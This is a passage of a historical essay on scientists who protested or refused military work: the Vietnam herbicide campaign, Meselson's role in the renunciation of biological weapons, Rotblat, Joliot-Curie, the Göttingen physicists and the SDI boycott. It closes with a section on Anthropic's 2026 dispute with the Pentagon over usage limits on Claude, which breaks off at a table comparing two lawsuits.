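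Nobody from Fort Detrick seems to have played a visible part in the protests. Zierler (2008), in *Inventing Ecocide*, describes a paper that C. E. Minarik, the director of its plant science laboratory, gave at a weed-control conference in January 1968. Minarik stressed the military value of defoliation, doubted that it would do lasting harm, and suggested that the dead trees would make excellent charcoal. (A trade journal reported that the Defense Department had rejected his original paper, so this may not be quite what he thought.)

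Of the scientists in the campaign, Arthur Galston, a plant physiologist at Yale, came closest to having helped develop the herbicides. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, he found in his doctoral research that a small dose of the compound TIBA made soybeans flower sooner, and that a large dose made them shed their leaves and die. TIBA was not an ingredient of any of the agents sprayed in Vietnam, so he had studied how chemicals defoliate plants but had not made Agent Orange. The other leading critics, such as the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and Bert Pfeiffer, a zoologist at the University of Montana, had no part in developing it. The critics could not threaten to stop work, because the Army did not depend on them. They could offer an expert judgement of what the spraying did, but they needed facts that the Pentagon controlled.

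### The petitions

Critics in Congress and the press attacked the spraying as early as March 1963, and the Federation of American Scientists called it chemical warfare in October 1964. In January 1966, 29 scientists from Harvard and nearby institutions, including Meselson, asked the White House to stop. They called the programme "barbarous" because destroying crops was an attack on everyone in the region, civilians included. Johnson told his staff to ignore them, according to a White House memo that Zierler cites.

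Galston and eleven other plant physiologists wrote a more modest letter that September. They said they were not offering political or military advice, but warned that the chemicals might damage food crops, persist in the soil and harm people and animals. A State Department official replied that their concerns were unfounded and that they could not understand the situation because they were not in Vietnam, and the critics spent the next few years trying to go there.

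Meselson and his Harvard colleague John Edsall were already circulating a larger petition. *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the organisers first approached prominent, politically moderate scientists, expecting liberals to follow. The petition asked for a high-level review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, an end to chemical attacks on people and crops in Vietnam, and a return to the American rule against using such weapons first. Twenty-two scientists, seven of them Nobel laureates, had signed when the organisers released it in September 1966. By the time it reached the White House on 14 February 1967, it had some 5,000 signatures, fewer than half as many as Linus Pauling had collected against nuclear tests.

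Johnson seems to have ignored this petition too. The Pentagon began a review of its policy but abandoned it. The petitioners may not have spoken for most scientists. In a survey that *Industrial Research* published the same month, 81 per cent of the scientists who responded supported defoliation in Vietnam. But the petition helped make chemical and biological weapons a public issue, and well-informed articles and books critical of American policy began to appear.

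### Three years of argument at the AAAS

Pfeiffer had meanwhile taken the question to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had about 120,000 members. In June 1966 he proposed that it study the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam, because nobody knew what they did to living things there. The AAAS council wanted to stay out of the argument about the war. That December it set up a committee on chemical and biological changes to the environment in general, and gave it almost no instructions.

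For the next two years the AAAS tried to get somebody else to do the study. Its committee suggested the National Academy of Sciences. Pfeiffer opposed this choice because the Academy advised the Pentagon on biological warfare and sponsored research fellowships at Fort Detrick. In September 1967 the AAAS wrote to the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, answered that qualified scientists had judged that "seriously adverse consequences will not occur". When the AAAS asked for the evidence, he cited the consensus of fifty to seventy people in the absence of "hard data".

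Foster also commissioned a review from the Midwest Research Institute, a private firm in Kansas City. Its staff did no fieldwork. In about two months they summarised 1,500 references and interviews with 147 people, but they gave only 16 pages to the ecological effects in Vietnam. A National Academy panel found that the review covered the literature adequately, but that the literature contained little about the ecological consequences of herbicides, especially after repeated heavy spraying. Pfeiffer had said much the same eighteen months earlier.

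The AAAS then asked the United Nations to investigate, with no result. In December 1968, the AAAS council finally told its staff to plan a field study. Aircraft had sprayed more than three million acres between Pfeiffer's first proposal and that decision.

Two smaller expeditions went first. Fred Tschirley, an ecologist at the Department of Agriculture, spent a month in Vietnam for the government in spring 1968. He found that the mangrove swamps had suffered most and thought the damage was reversible, though recovery might take a long time. Pfeiffer and another zoologist, Gordon Orians, spent two weeks there in March 1969, with support from small scientific groups. They visited many of the same places and called the damage very severe. Pfeiffer also told reporters that he had come under fire on a river and would probably have been killed if defoliation had not improved visibility, which supporters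 of the spraying were glad to repeat.

In December 1969 the AAAS provided $50,000 for a Herbicide Assessment Commission and asked Meselson to lead it. The AAAS left out Pfeiffer, whom its board considered too openly opposed to the war. Its caution had delayed the commission by three years, a period that included the heaviest spraying of the war, but it also made the commission hard to dismiss as an antiwar group.

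### Meselson, Kissinger and biological weapons

Meselson had already advised the government in the summer of 1963, when he worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He gave up on nuclear strategy there because he found it too complicated, and studied chemical and biological weapons instead. He wrote a critical report that officials filed and probably forgot. He had filled the report with secret information to give it authority, but later thought this had weakened it because few people were allowed to read it.

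He appealed to American interests as well as morality in his case against biological weapons. He argued that these weapons were cheap and best suited to surprise attacks on large populations. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so developing germ weapons would mainly help smaller countries and terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. Germ weapons were also of little use in battle, because infections take a day or more to make anyone ill.

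Meselson gained a way to reach the president in 1969, when Nixon made Henry Kissinger, Meselson's former neighbour in Cambridge, Massachusetts, his national security adviser. In June Nixon ordered the policy review that the 1967 petition had asked for. Meselson took no direct part in it, but he circulated papers on the disputed points and helped organise a conference. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons completely, along with the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals.

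Nixon had other reasons to do this. In March 1968 nerve gas from an Army test in Utah had drifted off the range and killed thousands of sheep, and the Army had at first denied carrying out any tests. In the summer of 1969 a Senate committee voted to cut all funds for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons. The programme had also grown mostly under Kennedy and Johnson, so Nixon could cut it without admitting a mistake.

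The scientists' influence is clearer in a smaller decision Nixon made three months later about toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He could keep them, keep only those that chemists could synthesise, or give them up. He gave them up, although none of his official advisers had recommended this. Primack and von Hippel say that he followed outside critics such as Meselson. The sheep deaths and budget cuts can hardly explain why he chose the strictest option.

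Meselson kept his security clearance even though he had organised a public petition against government policy, whereas Oppenheimer had lost his after arguing in private. Meselson was careful never to publish secrets. The journalist Seymour Hersh, who was writing a book on the subject, avoided asking him for information so as not to endanger his clearance. It probably also helped that Meselson called himself "a one issue man" and praised Nixon's record on that issue.

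Nixon's renunciation did not cover herbicides or tear gas. The government held that the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, did not apply to them. But Nixon also promised to submit the Protocol to the Senate, which had never approved it, and this gave opponents of the spraying another chance.

### The study of 2,4,5-T

By then the government had received evidence that 2,4,5-T might be dangerous to people. Bionetics Research Laboratories, under contract to the National Cancer Institute, had given it to pregnant mice and rats and found that many of their young were deformed or dead. The laboratory's report was dated August 1968 but did not become public for more than a year. In 1969 a law student who worked with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader obtained a copy. She passed it to William Haseltine, a graduate student at Harvard, who gave it to Meselson.

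That autumn Meselson and two colleagues took it to Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb on the General Advisory Committee twenty years earlier. DuBridge telephoned David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, while Meselson was still in his office, and the two agreed to restrict the chemical. The White House announced on 29 October that the military would use it only in areas "remote from population". Zierler says the administration acted quickly because the *Los Angeles Times* was about to publish the story. He also says that the spraying continued unabated until the following spring.

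Dow Chemical, one of the manufacturers, told DuBridge that dioxin, not 2,4,5-T itself, had probably caused the deformities. The laboratory's sample contained 27 parts per million of dioxin, whereas Dow tried to keep its own product below one. But new tests showed that even 2,4,5-T with about one part per million caused deformities in mice. On 15 April 1970 the government suspended the use of 2,4,5-T around American homes and on food crops, and Packard suspended the use of Agent Orange in Vietnam. Agent White was scarce, so nearly all large-scale defoliation ended within weeks, but crop destruction with Agent Blue continued.

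The laboratory's findings would probably have come out soon even without Meselson, so he may have hastened the suspension by only a few months. Fear for the health of Americans was the stronger cause, because the government could not easily go on spraying Vietnam with a chemical it had just banned from American gardens.

### Five weeks in Vietnam

Meselson's commission sent a list of possible studies to more than 200 scientists and held a five-day conference with 23 specialists. Meselson and three others then toured South Vietnam in August and September 1970. Arthur Westing, a forest ecologist, had tested herbicides for the US Forest Service and had no objection to their ordinary use. John Constable, a surgeon, had once gone to Vietnam to look for children burned by napalm, found very few, and told the newspapers so. Meselson chose him partly for that honesty. The third was Robert Cook, a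 graduate student at Yale.

The Pentagon refused to tell the commission where and when it had sprayed. In Saigon, the commission used a letter from the South Vietnamese prime minister's office to get helicopters, and the acting American commander later supplied more, with pilots under orders to "fly as directed". The team photographed forests from the air, interviewed sixty farmers and village officials, and froze samples of plants, fish, hair and breast milk in liquid nitrogen. But the Army kept its spraying records and its figures on birth defects secret, so the commission could not properly compare people who had been exposed with people who had not. It found some signs of more stillbirths, judged them inconclusive and asked for further study.

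The damage to plants was much easier to establish. Aircraft had sprayed about half of the coastal mangrove forest, and the commission found about 1,400 square kilometres of it "utterly destroyed", with almost nothing growing back years later. In mature hardwood forests north and west of Saigon, perhaps half the trees were dead and bamboo was taking over. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the loss of mangroves and expected recovery to take about a century. Recovery has been faster than that, at least where people have restored the forest. Zierler reports that mangrove preserves have returned nearly to their prewar state.

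The commission's findings on crops were more damaging to the military. The Harvard Crimson's *Herbicides in Vietnam* quotes the commission's estimate that the spraying had destroyed enough food for about 600,000 people. Nearly all of it would have gone to civilians, particularly the Montagnards, the peoples of the highlands.

In a letter to Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador, the AAAS Herbicide Assessment Commission (1970) examined one mission in detail. Officers had described the target, a river valley in Quang Ngai province, as an enemy food-growing area. They said that few people lived there, that the fields had recently expanded and produced far more than the inhabitants needed, and that Montagnards did not build terraces like those on the hillsides.

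Meselson and Constable checked each claim against their photographs and the Army's own map. The map showed more than 900 dwellings in the squares the aircraft had crossed, or about 5,000 inhabitants at six people per dwelling. The field boundaries had hardly changed since 1965. Crops covered about 800 hectares, roughly one per dwelling, which was just enough to feed a family. Defense Department publications stated that the local Montagnards had long grown rice on terraces. The letter acknowledged that the mission might have been unusual, but officers had offered it as a particularly well-planned example. Meselson later obtained an official Army figure of 17,000 civilians in the valley.

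### Why the spraying stopped

Bunker and General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, began reviewing the programme in November 1970, the month of the letter. In December they told Washington they had decided to phase it out. The White House announced the phase-out on 26 December, as the AAAS was about to hear the commission's findings in Chicago.

The best evidence of the scientists' influence is a secret memo written that week. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that Abrams and Bunker had not intended to announce their decision because they wanted to be able to resume spraying. Edward David, who had succeeded DuBridge as science adviser, wanted a prompt announcement to make the administration "less vulnerable to the criticism" in the commission's report. David had said that the criticism would have some basis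 in fact. Kissinger agreed that the announcement should be prompt, adding that news of the decision was leaking and that the Senate would soon hold hearings on the Geneva Protocol. He also recommended that any expansion of the programme require Nixon's approval. The commission had therefore helped to turn a quiet military decision, which the generals could have reversed, into a public commitment.

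It is harder to say whether the scientists influenced the military decision itself. Abrams had told Meselson in September that he thought the programme was worthless. Years earlier, *Effects of Crop Spraying in South Vietnam*, a Defense Department summary of two RAND Corporation studies, had reported that crop destruction had no significant effect on the enemy's food supply and might be turning civilians against the South Vietnamese government. A committee under Bunker acknowledged in 1968 that civilians had grown about 90 per cent of the crops destroyed the year before, but still recommended continuing. These doubts had not stopped the spraying, so the commission's letter may well have made a difference. The timing fits, but no document seems to show that Bunker or Abrams acted because of it.

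The war was also winding down. In March 1970 the military cut the number of spraying flights, citing its budget, and moved aircraft to other duties. Herbicide operations would probably have ended with the American withdrawal even if no scientist had objected. The scientists probably shortened the last stage of the programme but failed to stop it at its height. Nearly 80 per cent of the spraying took place between 1966 and 1969, while Johnson was ignoring petitions and the AAAS was trying to get another organisation to investigate.

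### Ford's order of 1975

Aircraft flew the last crop-destruction mission on 7 January 1971. The Army kept clearing the edges of its bases with herbicides, and in August Kissinger gave it until 1 December to stop (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, 1971).

Galston, Meselson and others had argued that nobody could destroy plants on that scale without harming people, and that herbicides were cheap enough for almost any army to copy the Americans. They then persuaded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee not to approve the Geneva Protocol while the administration insisted that the treaty permitted herbicides. The dispute already worried officials in February 1971, when *Memo for President Geneva Protocol* (1971) urged Nixon to end all herbicide use in Vietnam immediately. He did not, and the treaty stayed blocked for almost four more years.

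Ford broke the deadlock with a compromise. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 279*, Kissinger instructed officials to tell key senators that the president would renounce herbicides as a matter of national policy if this would get the Protocol ratified quickly. Ford signed the ratification in January 1975. On 8 April, *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation inside American bases or around their immediate defensive perimeters, under the rules that governed their use in the United States. The order required the president's advance approval for any use in war.

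Zierler goes too far in crediting the scientists with writing environmental concerns into international law. A White House statement repeated the American view that the Protocol did not cover herbicides, and Ford made his promise about future wars in an executive order, which a later president could revoke. But of all the parts of the outcome, the rival causes explain that promise least well. Health fears had already taken Agent Orange out of use, and the withdrawal from Vietnam would have ended the use of the other herbicides. Neither required the United States to give up herbicides in later wars, and military officials wanted to keep them. Ford gave them up because senators demanded it. Many of those senators also wanted to limit the president's power to wage war, and the scientists had given them a specific practice to object to.

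## Refusing to work: from Rotblat to the boycott of missile defence

Unlike the biologists who campaigned against herbicides, physicists could withhold labour that governments wanted, and from 1944 some refused to work on weapons.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat came from Poland to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Soon after the war began he proposed research on an atomic bomb, hoping the threat of one would deter Hitler from using his own. In January 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, where he measured the gamma rays that accompany fission.

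In *Rotblat Account*, written forty years later, Rotblat recalls a dinner that March at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he does not vouch for the exact words. Niels Bohr also warned him about a postwar arms race. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat says he made up his mind to leave in October 1944, when Chadwick told him that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos knew so early, but Rotblat was sure of the date.

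Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat and expected trouble with the Americans. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months, but they had put dates on invented conversations, so he could show that he had been elsewhere. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

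Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The first bomb test took place less than seven months after he left, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. The order to keep quiet about his reasons probably mattered more. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, and they never heard that he had left because the fear was groundless. Knowing this might not have led many to follow him, since some who agreed that the work should stop told him they feared for their careers.

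### Joliot-Curie and the French commission

Frédéric Joliot-Curie was in a much stronger position than Rotblat. He had won a Nobel Prize with his wife, Irène, and had led French research on chain reactions before the war. He became the scientific head of France's atomic energy commission when it was founded in 1946, and his team started the country's first reactor in December 1948. He told his staff and foreign journalists that France would not make atomic bombs.

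For most of that time, nobody in the government was asking him to make bombs. Mairson (2018), a thesis based on his papers, finds that he never directed the commission even to research them. It also quotes him reminding his staff in 1948 that France had announced a peaceful policy at the United Nations two years earlier. Mairson sees this reminder as a sign that he could influence policy. Perhaps he could, but France was still searching for its own uranium, so it gave up little by promising not to build a bomb.

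Joliot-Curie was also a Communist. On 5 April 1950 he told a party congress that communist scientists would "not give a jot of their science to make war against the Soviet Union". The American Institute of Physics reports that he told friends he did not know what more the government needed to fire him. On 28 April Premier Georges Bidault dismissed him, citing his public statements and his "unreserved acceptance" of the party's resolutions, according to Time. Irène lost her post at the commission a few months later.

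Frédéric Joliot-Curie's refusal to work on weapons was only part of the reason he lost his job. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) notes that a lobby for a French bomb was forming by then, and cites a historian's guess that officials feared losing American aid if he stayed. He had also framed his refusal as loyalty to the Soviet Union, which made it easy for Bidault to treat it as a political offence. Colleagues who had once sought him out at conferences now avoided him.

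France continued its nuclear programme without Joliot-Curie. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* describes a five-year plan of July 1952 that provided 38 billion francs and three reactors at Marcoule that could make plutonium. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Joliot-Curie might have opposed the plan if he had kept his post, but his own 1946 programme had included a 100,000-kilowatt reactor, which would also have made plutonium, whatever he intended it for.

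### The Göttingen eighteen

West German physicists announced that they would refuse weapons work before the country had any. In late 1956 the new defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, wanted nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces. Several leading physicists who had advised him in his previous post, as minister for atomic affairs, wrote to him privately and threatened to go public. When they met in January 1957, Strauß told them, so loudly that Weizsäcker still remembered it forty years later, that he wanted weapons made jointly by European allies and not by Germany alone (Lorenz 2011, *Protest der Physiker*). On 5 April Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the press that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery. Weizsäcker later admitted that he had smiled because he would now get his public declaration.

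Eighteen physicists signed the Göttingen Manifesto on 12 April 1957. They explained that a tactical bomb can destroy a small town and urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, according to the translation in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*. They stated that none of them would help to make, test or use a nuclear weapon, but they wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy. Six of the eighteen had been prisoners at Farm Hall.

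Strauß and Adenauer at first called the physicists naive. But even conservative newspapers praised them, and an election was five months away. Within days Adenauer invited five of them to the chancellery, where two generals lectured them and he gave them lunch. His spokesman then produced a joint statement drafted in advance. The physicists obtained some changes, but the text they signed stressed their agreement with the government about disarmament and left out the idea that Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons. The spokesman promised that the Bundeswehr would not get such weapons for 18 to 24 months, but no final decision was due in that period anyway.

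The government had to replace the signers' authority but not their labour, so one physicist was enough. Pascual Jordan, who had worked on quantum mechanics with two of the signers in the 1920s, wrote a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000 that called the declaration an invitation to collective suicide. Adenauer's party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech.

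Adenauer won an absolute majority. In March 1958 his party's members passed a resolution to equip the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons, and by 1963 the Bundeswehr had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which the two countries could use only by agreement. The physicists' refusal could not prevent this, because American laboratories had already built the warheads. West Germany never acquired its own bomb, but Lorenz thinks this was because its allies would not allow it, and that the declaration affected government policy for a few months at most. The declaration might have mattered more if the government had tried to build a bomb at home, since the signers included many of the country's leading nuclear physicists.

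Lorenz finds that the stand had mostly good consequences for the signers, including fame, and that moral responsibility was only one of their motives. They also wanted to protect civilian nuclear research. When promoting that research, Heisenberg described the nuclear industry as simply a further development of the chemical industry, which is uncomfortably close to Adenauer's remark about artillery.

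### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and rockets, many of them based in space, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Critics called it "Star Wars".

Two years later the SDI office began recruiting university researchers. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that James Ionson, who ran the office's science branch, claimed academics would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous". Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that his university "will not be so used".

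Ionson had given the programme's opponents a good argument for a boycott. At Cornell, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, circulated a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money, and physicists at the University of Illinois started one too. Signers of the national pledge, quoted by the American Physical Society, argued that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme and give it legitimacy. They were withholding an endorsement as well as their labour. According to Physics Today, Cornell began requiring applicants for SDI money to state that sponsors could not use the university's name in publicity.

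By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the boycott pledge, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, gives a later total of nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. Most signers had probably never received the money they were giving up. But they put their other grants at some risk, since a senior Pentagon official had told senators that he did not much want to fund outspoken opponents, even for basic research.

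The boycott found it harder to recruit people whose work the programme needed more. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explains that scientists at national and industrial laboratories seldom controlled where their funding came from, so signing the pledge might have meant promising to resign. Some instead signed *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Physics Today also reported that between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts.

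The SDI office replied that in early 1986 it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could pay for only a tenth of them, so nine out of ten applicants would have had to withdraw before it ran short of proposals to fund. This figure does not show how good the proposals were, and some of the best physicists had presumably not applied. Ionson said that most of the signers worked in irrelevant fields, and Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

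Many physicists who disliked SDI did not object to research on it. In a poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54 per cent considered the programme a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent did not. But 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research, the kind of work the pledge asked university scientists to refuse.

Congress meanwhile cut the SDI budget request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, according to The Scientist, and the request for 1988 from $5.8 billion to $3.9 billion. Time wrote in December 1987 that SDI had received about half of what the administration had hoped for since 1984, and that much of Congress's disbelief came from technical doubts. In April, a panel of the American Physical Society had reported in Physics Today (1987) that even judging whether beam weapons could be effective would take a decade or more of intensive research.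 That report came too late to explain the first cut, but other physicists had been making similar points for years, and the government was short of money.

Kogut credits the boycott's organisers with convincing many members of Congress. The effect of the pledge is hard to separate from that of the technical criticism, because many of the same people were behind both. The criticism was probably more important. Physicists could have told Congress that the lasers were far too weak without refusing any grants, whereas a boycott with no technical case would have shown only that many professors disliked the programme. But the pledge gave newspapers a number to print and made it difficult for the SDI office to present the universities as supporters.

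### How a refusal causes delay

An example with invented numbers shows why so many signatures could have so little effect on the work. Suppose a project needs 100 equally productive specialists for 24 months, or 2,400 specialist-months of work, and replacements take six months to find and train.

| Who refuses | Replacements | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10, at the start | 10 | 0.6 months |
| 10, at the start | None | 2.7 months |
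| 50, at the start | 50 | 3 months |
| 50, at the start | 10 | 17 months |
| 50, at the start | None | 24 months |
| 50, with three months left | None | 3 months |

If 50 of 100 specialists refuse and only ten replacements can be found, the remaining 50 do 300 specialist-months of work in the first six months. The replacements then raise the staff to 60, who need another 35 months for the other 2,100 specialist-months, so the project takes 41 months. Without any replacements, a refusing share *r* multiplies the duration by 1/(1 − *r*), so the delay grows faster than the share. If replacements are plentiful, losing half the staff delays the project by at most three months. Refusing late also causes little delay, because most of the work is already done.

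A single specialist who knows something nobody else does can hold up everyone else's work. Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that had helped inspire SDI, resigned from the Livermore laboratory, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. He was much harder to replace than a typical signer of the pledge. But it would be hard to show that his departure delayed anything, since the other beam weapons were also far from working. Governments can also get around a shortage of specialists by paying more or, like West Germany, relying on an ally's weapons.

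Refusing is also a coordination problem, because the first person to refuse may suffer the most for it without knowing whether others will follow. A public pledge helps because people can see how many others have signed. Rotblat had no such help, since he could not even tell his friends why he was leaving.

### Clean hands and lost access

Rotblat concluded from his work on the bomb that even pure research is soon applied, and he wanted to decide how his would be used. He moved into medical physics and stayed there for the rest of his academic career. On this view, scientists are responsible for what they help to make, even if someone else would have made it without them.

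The usual objection to resigning is that a scientist who leaves can no longer learn what is going on or argue about it. The Chicago scientists could write the Franck Report because they had stayed. Scientists with scruples who resign also leave the work to colleagues without any, who according to Rotblat were the majority. Roy Woodruff gave up running Livermore's nuclear weapons research in 1985 after a dispute with its managers. He remained at the laboratory, so he could tell Time with some authority that most of the staff would not support what Edward Teller had told Reagan about the X-ray laser.

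But staying can also help officials win support for a programme. The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued that every application for SDI money would signal endorsement to Congress, whatever disclaimer the applicant made, and Ionson evidently agreed that it would have this effect. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought it dishonest to use his standing as a scientist to judge a research programme he had not studied. That is a good reason not to make a public statement, but a scientist who accepts it can still refuse the money.

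An insider's influence depends largely on whether their objections reach anybody who will act on them. In 1945 they did not, so the dissenters in Chicago achieved very little by staying. Rotblat had little influence after leaving, either, until the war ended and he could speak. He then helped to found an association of atomic scientists in Britain, organised a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy called the Atom Train, and began to work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Joliot-Curie, by then an outcast, suggested to Russell that scientists issue a joint warning about nuclear weapons. Russell published it in July 1955 as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

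Rotblat's work with Russell led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His career shows that someone who leaves a weapons project can still become influential, though it took him many years and the work of others, including former colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos, later came to share his concern and worked with him at Pugwash.

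Forty years after leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he wouldn't join again in a similar situation, because moral ideas seem to "get thrown overboard once military action starts".

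## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two conditions on how the Pentagon could use its AI models. The company was already supplying the US military, whereas the physicists who refused Star Wars money had turned down work on weapons that might never exist. Anthropic owned its models and the Pentagon was a customer, so the company could set conditions that nobody on the Manhattan Project could have set on a bomb the Army owned.

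### A contract with two exceptions

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks. Much of what is known about the government's use of Claude comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance.

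Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it.

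In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

### What each side argued

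Anthropic's chief executive defended the two limits on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He said that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale that lawmakers had not foreseen. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought current AI too unreliable for them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

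Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon what mistakes its models made, so its limit on weapons rested on expertise. The limit on surveillance was a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid, on which an AI company has no special authority. But a promise to obey the law could not satisfy Amodei, because he objected that the law allowed too much surveillance.

The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Congress makes the laws that bind the armed forces, and an elected president commands them. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the military's fate, "not unelected tech executives".

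Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected on more practical grounds, writing that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic presumably meant this to make the limits more flexible, but a commander would have good reason to object to telephoning a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it.

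Michael's objection is strong against a company that approves or rejects operations one at a time, but much weaker against conditions agreed in advance. The Pentagon had worked under such conditions for two years without calling them a security risk. It could also have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The threats and what followed

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He added that none of the Pentagon's many other suppliers had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act.

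The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private companies to produce what national defence requires. Hegseth proposed to declare Claude essential and compel Anthropic to supply it without the two limits. Anthropic would still have owned Claude but lost its say over how the military used it, which is part of what proposals to nationalise AI development would do. The government never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide whether its powers extended that far.

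Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that its product was essential. They are not quite contradictory, because a government can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. But if the government suspected Anthropic of sabotage, forcing it to keep supplying the armed forces would make little sense.

On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

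The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March and was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover. The same day, Michael emailed him a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies had already begun to cut Anthropic off. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Accounts differ on whether it lost its federal contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its own, but the government argued in the Northern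 District of California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated and that its valuation had risen. The court attributed this to its March order suspending the measures.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
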